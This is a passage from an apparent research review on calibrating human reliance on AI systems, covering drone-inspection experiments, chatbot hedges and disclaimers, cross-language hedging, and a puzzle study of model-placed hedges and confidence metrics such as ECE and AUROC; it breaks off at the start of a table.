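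Time pressure is another possible explanation. Participants had 510 seconds to inspect 22 checkpoints. The researchers estimated that each checkpoint took 20 seconds with the drone and 25 by hand, including the flight there. A participant who used the drone for the first six and inspected the other 16 by hand would have needed 520 seconds, 10 more than allowed. Some of what the program counted as overtrust may have been a reasonable attempt to finish.

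Okamura and Yamada acknowledge that people may rely on automation to save time or effort. In their follow-up, they propose replacing the two success rates with expected utilities:

expected utility = (value of success × chance of success) + (value of failure × chance of failure)

Suppose a correct report is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, and inspecting by hand takes time worth 0.1. A user who is right 80 percent of the time by hand then averages 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70. A drone that is right 75 percent of the time averages 0.75, so relying on it is the better choice, although doing so would count as overtrust under the original test.

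The experiment does not show whether the sentence helped because it came at the right moment or simply because participants saw it. Every group had the gauge, and some also got a cue, but no group saw the sentence at every checkpoint or at random ones.

*Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction* (Fukuchi and Yamada, 2023) gives better evidence about timing. Participants had to read distorted characters in images, and could hand each image to an AI that was good at some styles and very poor at others. The cue was the AI's confidence in its reading. A model predicted how likely the participant was to use the AI with and without the cue, and the program showed the cue when doing so would bring that likelihood closer to the AI's real chance of success.

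Fukuchi and Yamada measured discrimination, here meaning whether people gave the AI the images it could read and kept the ones it couldn't. When the program showed cues at random, people's choices got worse as the cues became rarer. When it used the predictions, their choices hardly got worse. The 52 people who saw prediction-based cues took part later than those who saw random ones, so the comparison was not fully randomised. Still, the result suggests that an agent can leave out many of its cues if it chooses the right ones to give, which would be especially useful when it has to say them aloud.

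### Good weather, bad weather and back again

The first drone experiment tested only overtrust. *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020) reports a second, in which the weather changed twice so that participants could trust the drone too much or too little. All 70 participants finished this time. They inspected 24 checkpoints in three blocks of eight. The weather went from good to bad and back for some participants, and from bad to good and back for the others. The drone was right 88 percent of the time in good weather and 50 percent in bad. In a separate trial, 32 people inspecting by hand had got 83 percent right in good weather and 79 percent in bad.

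Half the groups saw the same sentence as before. It also appeared when people inspected by hand even though the drone was better. The sentence is about the choice rather than the drone, so it could work in this case without rewording, whereas "I may be wrong" could not.

| Share inspected by hand | First block | Second block | Third block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, bad, good: no cue | 23% | 28% | 26% |
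| Good, bad, good: sentence | 19% | 50% | 22% |
| Bad, good, bad: no cue | 46% | 32% | 63% |
| Bad, good, bad: sentence | 45% | 22% | 71% |

The result for overtrust held up. When the weather turned bad, manual inspection rose by 31 percentage points with the warning and 5 without it. It fell again when the weather improved, so the warnings had not left people generally suspicious of the drone. Participants took about nine minutes on average and were allowed 20, so running out of time can't explain why the group without the warning kept relying on the drone here.

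The evidence on undertrust is weaker. When the weather turned good, manual inspection fell by 23 points with the warning and 14 without it. Okamura and Yamada tested each fall separately and found only the first statistically significant, but they did not test whether the two falls differed. Participants also had little to gain from relying on the drone, which was only five points better than manual inspection.

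By the third block, participants who had started in bad weather adjusted well even without a cue. Okamura and Yamada think 16 inspections had been enough for them to learn how the drone behaved. In that case, the sentence mainly helped people learn sooner what they would have learned anyway.

In a third experiment, from Okamura's thesis, 32 people supervised a drone that flew itself along a course, and could take over the steering when they wanted. Those without a cue strayed 3.5 metres from the line on average, compared with 2.7 metres for the autopilot alone. Those who saw a written warning strayed 2.4 metres, though the difference between the groups narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06). Okamura found the warning's effect milder than in the earlier two experiments and suspected that reading while steering was an extra burden. A spoken warning might avoid that problem, but all three experiments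 showed the warning as text.

### Estimating who is better

To use the test, a designer has to know whether the user or the agent is more likely to be right. Okamura and Yamada set the drone's reliability and could measure how well people did by hand, but they used an average for people. A participant who could spot only 45 percent of potholes correctly would have got the same warning and done worse by following it.

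For a real product, they suggest calculating the agent's reliability from its sensors and algorithms, and the user's from practice runs. *Who Should I Trust* (2023) also argues for estimating both, because a warning that the AI has low confidence is bad advice for a user who is even less likely to be right.

Estimating reliability is harder with a chatbot, because people ask it about almost anything. *CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) describes a chatbot that compares an estimate of the user's trust with an estimate of its own trustworthiness and shows a message when they differ. The starting value for trustworthiness, 92.5 percent, was the underlying model's score on a general knowledge benchmark. Participants' initial trust averaged 66 percent on the same scale. The program therefore registered undertrust in all 15 sessions before anyone had asked a question, and it found a mismatch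 at 72 percent of all steps.

When this program detected overtrust, it displayed "Please verify the output carefully. The system can make mistakes." On its own, the message left the trust estimate unchanged at 21 of 26 steps. The study had 15 participants and no group without warnings, so it can't establish why. But the message was general, and participants saw either it or its counterpart for undertrust most of the time. In those ways it was more like the drone's gauge than the sentence in the balloon.

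Another approach is to respond to trust alone. Srinivasan and Thomason (2025), in *Adjust for Trust*, asked people to rate their trust in an AI adviser after each problem. Doctors accepted 26 percent of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8 percent when it was lower. They rejected 68 percent of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40 percent otherwise. Giving reasons against the advice when trust was high, and reasons for it when trust was low, cut inappropriate reliance by up to 38 percent. This method doesn't require either success rate, but users have to keep reporting their trust. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from the interactions instead, but their estimates weren't accurate enough.

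The test also assumes that the user can do the task, but many people consult a chatbot because they can't. In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, people who overrode a language model were right less often than the model. Okamura and Yamada's test would have classed those people as undertrusting the model, and the program would have nudged them towards the model's answers, which were mostly wrong. They needed a third option, such as looking the answer up, and a warning for chatbot users would have to point them to it.

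## Hedges and disclaimers in chatbot answers

A chatbot can warn users about a single answer by hedging it, and users who can't judge the answer themselves can then look it up. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested hedges under these conditions. The chatbot it copied is long out of date, but the experiment is still a good place to start because it shows separately what people did with right and wrong answers.

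### "I'm not sure, but" in answers to medical questions

Participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any resource they liked. The researchers chose questions that most lay people wouldn't be able to answer from memory or with a single search. Most participants also saw an answer, with links, from a fictional search engine called "AI system A". The answers actually came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023, and the researchers selected questions so that four of its answers were right and four were wrong.

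One group of 104 people saw the AI's answers without hedges. For a second group of 92, half the answers opened with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like". For a third group of 94, half opened with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". A fourth group of 114 got no AI answers. The survey software chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was wrong.

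First-person hedges lowered agreement with the AI from 80.9 to 74.8 percent and confidence in its answers from 3.95 to 3.66 on a five-point scale. They raised participants' accuracy from 63.9 to 72.8 percent. Impersonal hedges lowered agreement to 77.6 percent and confidence to 3.80, and raised accuracy to 67.9 percent, but none of these changes was statistically significant. Participants with no AI were the most accurate, at 74.2 percent, as would be expected when the AI was right only half the time.

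In this design, a rise in accuracy means that discrimination improved. Each question had two possible answers and the AI was right on half of them, so a person who rejected more answers at random would lose as many correct answers as they gained:

accuracy = ½ + ½ × (share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted)

First-person hedges therefore helped these participants more than the general warning helped Ann. The table breaks down the result, with figures for wrong answers and d′ calculated from the accuracy rates that Kim and colleagues published.

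| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges on any answer | 88.5% | 67.0% | 0.76 |
| First-person group: answers without a hedge | 92.2% | 56.4% | 1.26 |
| First-person group: hedged answers | 89.2% | 48.0% | 1.29 |
| Impersonal group: answers without a hedge | 94.8% | 67.2% | 1.18 |
| Impersonal group: hedged answers | 83.1% | 52.0% | 0.91 |
| No AI: participant's answer happened to match | 77.9% | 35.3% | 1.15 |

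People in the first-person group told right answers from wrong ones about equally well whether or not an answer had a hedge, which makes sense because the hedges appeared at random. The group as a whole did better than people who never saw a hedge, even on answers without one.

The most likely explanation is that a few hedges reminded people that the AI could be wrong, and some of them checked. People in the first-person group reported doing their own internet search for 34 percent of hedged answers and 23 percent of the others, compared with 19 percent in the group without hedges. Across both hedged groups, 13 people wrote that the AI's uncertainty had prompted them to search for themselves, and 11 wrote that it had prompted them to use the links. If this is right, people told right answers from wrong ones by searching, and the hedges only prompted them to search, so a user with no time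 to search would gain much less.

These results warrant some caution because Kim and colleagues label the split between right and wrong answers as exploratory, the rows of the table come from separate statistical models, and the difference in internet searching between the groups was not significant. The AI was also often wrong, which made checking its answers unusually worthwhile. If an agent were right 95 percent of the time and hedged half its answers at random, users who checked the hedged answers would find 19 out of 20 correct.

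### "I" or "it"

The evidence for Kim and colleagues' conclusion that first-person hedges have a stronger effect than impersonal ones is weaker than it looks. First-person hedges had significant effects and impersonal hedges didn't, but the two groups did not differ significantly from each other in agreement, confidence or accuracy. They differed only in how much they wanted to use the system again, which averaged 2.91 out of 5 in the first-person group and 3.36 in the impersonal group. When the researchers compared hedged and unhedged answers within each group, the impersonal hedge reduced agreement by 14 percentage points and the first-person hedge by 6.

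Both patterns would make sense if users take "I'm not sure" to be about the system and "It's not clear" to be about the question. Participants' explanations fit this. When asked why the AI expressed uncertainty, 21 percent of the first-person group blamed its limitations, compared with 7 percent of the impersonal group. The impersonal group was more likely to blame conflicting information or a hard question (52 percent, compared with 41 percent of the first-person group).

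In Lee and See's terms, the impersonal hedge would then have greater specificity. It lowered acceptance of the answer it was attached to but didn't make users more careful with other answers. The impersonal group accepted 67 percent of the wrong answers that had no hedge, the same as people who never saw a hedge. Such a hedge could work well for an agent that hedges most of its errors and little else. For an agent that often fails to detect its errors, "I'm not sure" might be safer, because it seems to make users more wary in general.

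### Wording that follows the model's confidence

Kim and colleagues' hedges were random by design. Steyvers and colleagues instead selected trials in which the wording matched the model's confidence, and in those trials readers were better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The Bayes factor for this improvement, which measures how many times better the data fit a real difference than no difference, was above 100 in two of their three experiments and 6.5 in the other, which is respectable but much weaker evidence. People's confidence still tended to be less accurate than the model's own, so the wording closed only part of the gap.

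In these experiments, longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Three words at the start of an answer may therefore be a better way to express doubt than several sentences of caveats.

### A disclaimer on every medical answer

Chatbots add some caveats because of the topic. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 5,151 American users of generative AI each rated one screenshot of a chatbot conversation. The chatbot answered a question about caring for a snake plant, a physics calculation, or the dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. One version of the medical answer correctly gave the usual starting dose as 100 mg twice a day, while another gave it as 500 mg. Both versions ended with "Consult a healthcare professional for personalized guidance."

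The disclaimer on the medical answers is good advice, but it can't help anyone tell a right answer from a wrong one. Among participants who also saw an indication of the chatbot's confidence, medical answers got an average accuracy rating of 3.60 out of 5, slightly below gardening (3.73) and physics (3.75). The gap between ratings of right and wrong answers did not differ significantly by topic, so people were slightly warier of medical answers but no better at judging them. Only the medical answers carried a disclaimer, so the experiment can't show whether the disclaimer or the subject made people wary.

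A disclaimer such as "I'm not sure" also gives users no reason to doubt an answer if they think it is there for some reason other than uncertainty. A few of Kim and colleagues' participants thought the AI hedged so that its makers could avoid liability, or because it had been programmed not to give medical advice without a caveat.

### Confident wording

Models rarely hedge. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined explanations from six models of the GPT-4o generation and earlier. They found words of certainty, such as "definitely", in 23 to 36 percent of the explanations and hedges in 4 to 9 percent. They also ran an experiment on how such words affect readers.

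Each of 800 participants saw one picture with a short description of someone's conduct, along with an AI's step-by-step reasoning and verdict on whether the conduct was morally acceptable. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers had removed a necessary step, introduced a contradiction, or inserted an invented detail. They also made the wording hedged ("might", "perhaps"), neutral ("likely", "suggests") or confident ("definitely", "without doubt") without changing the content. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, how much they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system with similar judgements.

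People reported an error in 50.4 percent of cases with hedged wording, 47.0 percent with neutral wording and 40.5 percent with confident wording. Their agreement and trust ratings hardly changed with the wording. A researcher using only a trust questionnaire would have concluded that tone made no difference.

It is less clear that confident wording made participants worse at telling flawed reasoning from sound reasoning. They reported errors in 15.5 percent of the sound reasoning and in an average of 58 percent of the flawed reasoning (39.4 percent for missing steps, 69.0 percent for contradictions and 66.3 percent for invented details). The figures for each tone are all below 58 percent, so they must mix sound and flawed reasoning. Confident wording may have made real errors harder to notice, or it may have made people less inclined to report any error, real or imagined. For example, if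 reports fell from 58 to 50 percent on flawed reasoning and from 15.5 to 11 percent on sound reasoning, d′, which measures the ability to tell the two apart, would stay at about 1.2.

Park and colleagues report that the effect was strongest for missing steps, which suggests that people overlooked at least some real errors. Missing steps were also the most common flaw in explanations from the commercial models they examined. But they did not report false alarms separately for each tone, which would be needed to settle the matter.

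The paper concludes that hedged wording encourages better-calibrated judgements, but its results don't fully support this, since hedged and neutral wording produced similar rates of error reports. The experiment gives designers more reason to remove confident words such as "definitely" than to add hedges such as "perhaps".

Moral verdicts are also a difficult test because people disagree about them. When the reasoning was sound but the verdict contradicted the view of most people who had labelled the case, 27 percent of participants reported an error in the reasoning, compared with 4 percent when the verdict matched that view. Some of them were evidently objecting to the verdict, not the reasoning, so factual answers would give a cleaner measure.

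### How people read the same phrase

A hedge communicates a degree of doubt only if readers agree roughly on what it means. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people chose to rely on an answer that opened with each of a long list of phrases. A few of them:

| Opening words | People who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
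| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

People agree about the extremes. In the middle, "I'm pretty sure" divided them almost exactly in half, so a designer who used it to mean "probably right" would be sending two different messages. "Pretty confident" earned far more reliance than "pretty sure", although few writers would choose between them with any care. (The smaller differences mean little. The published percentages all move in steps of four, as they would with 25 judgements per phrase, and the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" would then come down to four people.)

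Expressing more doubt doesn't always lower trust. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou cite an experiment from Xu, Song and Lee's *Confronting verbalized uncertainty* (2025) as evidence that medium levels of expressed uncertainty increase trust. Perhaps an agent that admits to some doubt seems more honest than one that never does. Marketing research that Kim and colleagues cite similarly found that hedges persuade best when they are in the first person and suggest that something is likely, as "probably" does. A mild hedge could therefore raise trust in an answer when it was meant to lower it. Whether the extra trust is good depends on whether the answer is right, which a trust rating doesn't measure.

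Readers also have to guess why an agent is hedging, and a sensible guess depends on how often it hedges. If an agent gets 70 of 100 questions right and hedges 40 percent of its wrong answers and 5 percent of its right ones, it hedges 12 wrong answers and 3 or 4 right ones, so a hedge means the answer is probably wrong. A second agent might be equally accurate but have a more hesitant manner, hedging 70 percent of its wrong answers and 55 percent of its right ones. It would then hedge 21 wrong answers and 38 or 39 right ones. Its hedged answers would be right about two times in three, so a reader who knows its habits should give its hedges less weight.

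### The same hedge in another language

Linguists have found that Japanese speakers hedge routinely, while German and Mandarin speakers use more words that express certainty. Rathi and colleagues studied the effects of chatbots following these patterns.

In one study, GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models, all since superseded, answered 7,494 multiple-choice questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin, and were prompted to include a phrase expressing a degree of certainty. Annotators fluent in each language sorted GPT-4o's phrases into weak, moderate and strong. In Japanese, 59 percent were weak. Strong phrases made up 80 percent in Mandarin, 53 percent in German and 42 percent in English. Strong phrases were a poor guide to accuracy, since GPT-4o was only slightly more accurate when it used them and the Llama models were no more accurate.

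The researchers then recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese, who did half the task in that language and half in English. Participants saw hard geography questions with the opening words of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on the AI or look the answer up.

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o answers with a strong phrase that were wrong | 11.3% | 16.0% | 15.4% | 14.9% |
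| People relying on a strong phrase | 66.3% | 54.5% | 61.9% | 78.9% |
| The two multiplied: "overreliance risk" | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.6% | 11.7% |

People relied more on phrases in Japanese than in English, whether the phrases expressed weak, moderate or strong confidence. The same people judged both languages, so the difference can't come from Japanese speakers being more trusting in general. Rathi and colleagues conclude that the extra hedges in Japanese answers don't protect users, because users discount them.

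Participants saw only the opening words of each answer, so this experiment can't measure how well people tell right answers from wrong ones. The "overreliance risk" assumes that people would rely on a strong phrase equally often whether the answer after it was right or wrong, but a real answer gives them more information to judge by. The measure also leaves out how often strong phrases occur. Multiplying it by their frequency gives about 3 confidently worded errors accepted per 100 answers in English and 5 in German. In Japanese, at most 41 percent of phrases can have been strong, so the figure is below 5, and Japanese is no longer clearly the worst. However, this count excludes wrong answers that people accept despite a weak phrase, which would be more common in Japanese.

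Discounting a Japanese hedge may be reasonable. GPT-4o got about 77 percent of the Japanese questions right. Even if all its errors had come with a weak phrase, about 60 percent of the answers with weak phrases would still have been right. Readers who took each hedge as seriously as they would in English might have rejected many correct answers. It is safer to test a phrase again in every other language, and to measure how often the model uses it there, than to rely on tests with English speakers.

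### Numbers and labels instead of words

Instead of hedging in words, an agent could state its confidence as a number. A figure such as "70 percent" doesn't depend on manner of speaking, and it lets a user compare two answers directly. Both Kim and colleagues and Warren and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which numerical confidence improved people's performance on a task. Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight young chatbot users, most of whom preferred percentages to labels such as "high confidence" because the percentages seemed more exact.

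In the large screenshot experiment, some participants saw a label stating high or low confidence, the same information in a speech bubble, or a percentage (85% or 30%). Others saw icons for the answer's sources, either alone or with a sentence such as "Plant experts agree" or "Not many sources list these same instructions". A control group saw only the answer. The researchers paired both high and low confidence with right and wrong answers, so the indicators did not show whether an answer was right.

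Percentages had no clear advantage over labels, bubbles or sentences as a way to show confidence. High confidence raised the perceived accuracy of an answer from 3.62 to 3.77 out of 5, and the size of this effect did not differ significantly between formats. Initial trust was slightly lower with percentages than with the other formats. Sentences combined with source icons got the highest ratings for giving people enough information to evaluate the answer.

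These effects are small, but so was people's own ability to judge the answers. They rated right answers at 3.77 and wrong ones at 3.62, the same gap that the meaningless indicators produced. So on average, "high confidence" on a wrong answer cancelled out whatever people had noticed for themselves. Once participants learned whether the answer was correct, the type of indicator no longer made a significant difference to their trust. Correctness then mattered far more than anything else, and trust dropped further on average among people who had seen high confidence. Participants rated a single static picture and had no decision to make, so the experiment can't show how the indicators would affect reliance.

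The interviews suggest that a percentage is less exact than it looks because people interpret it differently. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, others as the proportion of the answer that was right, and others as how closely the answer followed its source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked the answer: "okay, you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". Several switched between meanings during one interview. Someone who thinks "85 percent" means the answer has been verified will check it less than someone who thinks it means the answer has about a one in seven chance of being wrong.

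People also don't seem to look for confidence numbers. In Warren and colleagues' survey of 1,000 American chatbot users, asking the AI how confident it was was one of the least common ways of verifying an answer. Searching online and reviewing the AI's sources were among the most common.

Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *U-Lens* that expressing doubt in words fits how people use chatbots, because they already ask questions, interpret answers and make decisions in ordinary language. Kim and colleagues add that a hedge is part of the answer, whereas people can overlook a label beside it or a notice shown at sign-up. Words can also give a reason for the doubt, which a bare score can't.

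Readers can't tell from "fairly sure" exactly how likely the answer is to be right, or from "85 percent" what is 85 percent likely. An agent could avoid both problems by writing, "I'm about 70 percent sure of the starting dose." The model would still have to be well calibrated, and none of these experiments tested such a sentence.

The longer an answer is, the more important it is to specify which part is doubtful. When Mei and colleagues asked 12 people to mark anything uncertain in long AI-written texts, the participants marked single dates, whole sentences, entire paragraphs, and pairs of statements that seemed to contradict each other. One participant found it hard to tell whether she was uncertain about a passage. A hedge at the top of such a text, or one score for the whole text, doesn't help readers identify which parts are uncertain.

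Mei and colleagues built a system, U-Lens, that picks out the passages most in need of checking, explains what may be wrong with each, and offers ways to respond. In a test, 18 people with a limited budget for checking verified text more efficiently and with less effort using U-Lens than using ordinary confidence cues. U-Lens changed the selection, the explanations and the layout together, so the gains can't be attributed to wording alone. But a plain chatbot answer could use the same idea. "Check the starting dose against the leaflet in the box" takes no more room than a reminder to consult a professional, and it directs the reader to the figure that might be wrong.

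## A puzzle partner that voices doubt

A hedge, like advice to check a particular figure, helps only if what it flags is likely to be wrong. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) measured how much the placement of hedges matters. They gave one group of people hedges only on an agent's errors, and another group the same hedges wherever the agent's own uncertainty was high.

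### The task and the five versions

The experiment used recordings of a puzzle game in which a person and an AI rebuild a pattern of four blocks from a set of 24 pieces, many of them similar. Only the person, called the Helper, can see the pattern, and only the AI, called the Worker, can see the pieces. A Helper might write "Place the pink spiral piece at the top left" when there are two pink spirals, one clockwise and one counter-clockwise. In the recordings, the Worker (GPT-4.1, now an old model) often picked a piece and repeated the Helper's vague description back, so the Helper couldn't tell when it had picked the wrong one.

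Poelitz and colleagues asked 210 adults in the UK to read these games up to one of the Worker's messages and judge that message as if they were the Helper. Participants rated how likely the Worker was to have chosen the intended piece and how confident it sounded. They then chose whether to proceed, have the move undone, ask the Worker to explain or verify, or give a more specific instruction. The study counted proceeding as accepting the placement.

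Each participant saw one of five versions of the same placements. The last column, d′, measures how well people distinguished correct placements from wrong ones, and is calculated from the published acceptance rates.

| Version | What participants saw | Right placements accepted | Wrong placements accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | The Worker's original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 0.02 |
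| Described | The message plus a precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% | 0.61 |
| Hedged | The description, plus a hedge on about half of the wrong placements | 73.7% | 36.4% | 0.98 |
| Self-hedged | The description, plus the same hedge where the model's own uncertainty was high | 60.1% | 50.2% | 0.25 |
| Visible board | The original message and a view of the Worker's board | 64.8% | 30.1% | 0.90 |

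People who saw only the original messages did no better than chance, accepting right and wrong placements equally often and rating both about equally likely to be correct. With a description and a well-placed hedge, they accepted fewer than half as many wrong placements and nearly as many right ones. They did about as well as people who could see the board.

### What the description did and what the hedge did

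The description alone accounts for half of the fall in wrong acceptances. It cut them by 21 percentage points while barely reducing right ones, and added only about five words to the message. If the Worker reports that it placed a pink counter-clockwise spiral, the Helper can look at the target and see that the spiral should turn the other way.

The description did this without making the Worker sound less confident. Participants rated the Worker's apparent confidence at 85.5 out of 100 with the original message and 85.7 with the description. A questionnaire about how confident the agent seemed would therefore not have detected the improvement.

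Adding the hedge cut wrong acceptances by another 21 points and right ones by 5. The evidence for this second step is weaker, because the fall in wrong acceptances was only just significant (p = 0.049) and the improvement in people's ratings of right and wrong placements was not significant. The experiment also didn't test the hedge without a description, so it can't show whether "I'm not sure this is the piece you meant" would help a Helper who had nothing to compare with the target.

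Nobody could use this hedge in a real product, because the researchers placed it by looking up which moves were wrong. The result shows how much a hedge could achieve if an agent detected half its errors and never raised a false alarm.

### When the model's own uncertainty placed the hedge

For the self-hedged version, Poelitz and colleagues asked the model, in a separate request, to assign a probability to each of the 24 pieces. They then calculated the entropy of these probabilities, which measures how widely they are spread, and added a hedge whenever it exceeded a fixed threshold. They chose the threshold so that hedges would appear about as often as the model made errors.

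Both kinds of hedging lowered the Worker's apparent confidence by about the same amount (to 58.5 out of 100 with hedges on known errors and 56.6 with hedges from the model's own uncertainty). But only the hedges on known errors helped people much in deciding when to rely on it. With hedges from the model's own uncertainty, the gap between the shares of right and wrong placements people accepted was 27 percentage points smaller, a statistically significant difference.

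The damage came mostly from false alarms, where the model's uncertainty flagged a correct placement. People who saw only the description accepted 87 percent of these placements, while those who also saw the hedge accepted 49 percent. For wrong placements that were flagged, acceptance was 57 percent without the hedge and 41 percent with it. The hedge therefore shrank the gap in acceptance between right and wrong flagged placements from 30 points to 8. It seems to have led people to reject correct placements even though the description gave them good evidence to accept.

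(Only 13 placements were false alarms, and the researchers report the fall from 87 to 49 percent as a description of the data, not as a tested result.)

The Worker was right on about 36 percent of the placements that participants rated. Applying the acceptance rates to 100 such placements gives the following totals.

| | Right placements accepted, of 36 | Wrong placements accepted, of 64 | Share of accepted placements that are right |
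|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 28 | 50 | 36% |
| Described | 28 | 37 | 44% |
| Hedged | 27 | 23 | 53% |
| Self-hedged | 22 | 32 | 40% |
| Visible board | 23 | 19 | 55% |

With hedges on known errors, the Helper makes 13 fewer wrong placements and 2 fewer right ones than with the description alone. With hedges based on the model's own uncertainty, the Helper makes 4 fewer wrong placements and 7 fewer right ones. The Helper would have done better to use the description alone and reject 11 of the accepted placements at random, since about 6 of those 11 would have been wrong.

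This comparison is weak evidence, because none of the differences between the described and self-hedged versions was statistically significant. It is safer to conclude that the model's own hedges showed no sign of improving on the description and clearly did worse than hedges placed on known errors.

The experiment was also close to the hardest possible test for hedges. The researchers used only the first two puzzles of each game, where the Worker did worst, and on those turns the model's stated probabilities did not separate right placements from wrong ones. Of the 42 placements that got a hedge, 69 percent were wrong, compared with 64 percent of all placements, so the hedges were nearly random. Random hedges had helped people in the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues, but those participants could respond to a hedge by searching the web, while the Helper couldn't see the pieces and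 had nothing similar to consult.

### Judging a recording

Participants judged recorded turns and their choices didn't change the game, so the results show only what people intended to do, not what would have happened next. In a live game, a Helper who doubts a right placement might ask "Is it the clockwise one?", get a yes, and lose only a few seconds. A Helper who has the piece removed would lose more time. When hedges appeared on known errors, people asked for an undo on 20 percent of turns, asked for an explanation on 12 percent and gave a more specific instruction on 17 percent, so how much time a false alarm wasted in practice would depend a lot on which of these they chose.

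People also liked the least useful version best, the one with the original, generic messages. They rated the interaction's smoothness 4.08 out of 5 with those messages, 3.29 with well-placed hedges and 3.00 with the board in view. They also thought the AI had understood the Helper best in the generic version, where they accepted 78 percent of its mistakes. A company that chose its agent's wording by user satisfaction would probably choose this version.

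### Two measures of a model's confidence

How well an agent can place hedges depends on the quality of its confidence score. Researchers usually report two numbers, which measure different aspects of that quality.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures whether confidence matches accuracy on average. The researcher sorts answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

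ECE = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin × |accuracy − average confidence|)

Steyvers and colleagues measured discrimination in their models and readers with AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". AUROC is the chance that a right answer gets more confidence than a wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 means guessing, and 1 is perfect.

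Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90 percent confidence, of which 42 are right, and 40 answers with 50 percent confidence, of which 20 are right. The first group is 20 points overconfident and the second is exactly calibrated, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12. The AUROC is about 0.60. Relabeling every "90 percent" as "70 percent" lowers the ECE to zero but leaves the AUROC at 0.60, because the order of the answers hasn't changed. The model's stated confidence now matches its accuracy, but anyone who uses it to decide which answers to hedge will pick the same ones as before.

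Something similar happened with GPT-4.1 in the puzzle. One source of confidence was its token probabilities, which are the probabilities a model computes for each word or part of a word it might write next, including the number of the piece it is about to place. The other was its elicited belief, the spread of probabilities it gave when the researchers asked for it separately. Across 554 placements, 53 percent of which were right, the two compared as follows.

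| Source of confidence | Average confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 97% | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| Token probabilities, rescaled | 53% | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| Elicited belief | 55% | 0.15 | 0.65 |

The model's token probabilities indicated near certainty about moves that were right about half the time. Its elicited belief was, on average, far closer to its actual accuracy. But the elicited belief's AUROC for distinguishing right placements from wrong ones was only 0.003 higher than that of the raw token probabilities, a negligible difference (p = 0.41), although Poelitz and colleagues describe it as better at this. Rescaling the token probabilities to fit past results also removed most of the calibration gap. Asking a model for its confidence may therefore produce more realistic percentages without improving its choice of which statements to hedge.

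The rule that placed the hedges used entropy, an even weaker signal. Entropy measures how unsure the model is among all 24 pieces, but a Helper needs to know whether the one piece on the board is wrong. For GPT-4.1, entropy predicted errors with an AUROC of only 0.55.

Newer models did somewhat better. For GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, the figure was 0.66 when the model saw the puzzle as images. If it hedged whenever its entropy was above the median, it would hedge on 68 percent of its wrong placements and 41 percent of its right ones. In 100 placements with 33 errors, it would hedge on about 22 wrong placements and 27 right ones, so 45 percent of the placements with a hedge would be wrong, compared with 21 percent of those without one. A Helper who could check placements easily would find the hedges useful, but one who rejected every placement with a hedge would throw away more right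 ones than wrong ones.

### Doubt that misses the look-alikes

Poelitz and colleagues replayed turns from the game with instructions that ranged from very precise to "Place the next piece." As the instructions became vaguer, all three models made more errors, stated higher uncertainty and held back from placing a piece more often.

The researchers then kept the instruction the same and added pieces that looked like the target. Errors rose about as steeply as they had with vague instructions, but uncertainty rose only about a fifth as much. The models tended to move most of their probability from the right piece to one similar piece, rather than spread it over the look-alikes. When GPT-4.1 worked from images, its top choice changed on 38 percent of turns, and 79 percent of those changes were to a look-alike, with nearly as much confidence as before.

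An agent's hedges are most valuable when they draw on something the user can't see. The Helper wrote the instruction and can see that "the pink piece" is vague, but only the Worker can see that the set contains five near-copies of the target. The models' uncertainty responded least to those near-copies.

The models also rarely voiced doubt. Given images, GPT-4.1 asked a clarifying question on 3.5 percent of instructions, GPT-5 on 16.7 percent and GPT-5.5 on 6.2 percent. All three used a general hedge on fewer than 1 percent. GPT-5's questions were reasonably well placed. It asked on 22 percent of the turns where the recorded Worker had chosen wrongly and 11 percent of those where the Worker had chosen correctly (p = 0.02), although this difference nearly disappeared when the researchers described the pieces in text. Most of the questions named the confusing piece, so a Helper could answer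 in a word or two. An unnecessary question also does less harm than a misplaced hedge, because the model hasn't yet placed a piece for the Helper to reject.

### Asking models to hedge

Most tests of hedging use factual questions rather than puzzle pieces. For *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) collected people's ratings of how confident thousands of phrases sound, then trained a small program to give a model's wording a numerical confidence score. This let them calculate ECE and AUROC for ordinary sentences. They tested each model on short factual questions, first with no special instructions and then with instructions to hedge when uncertain.

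| Model | ECE, no instruction | ECE, asked to hedge | AUROC, no instruction | AUROC, asked to hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
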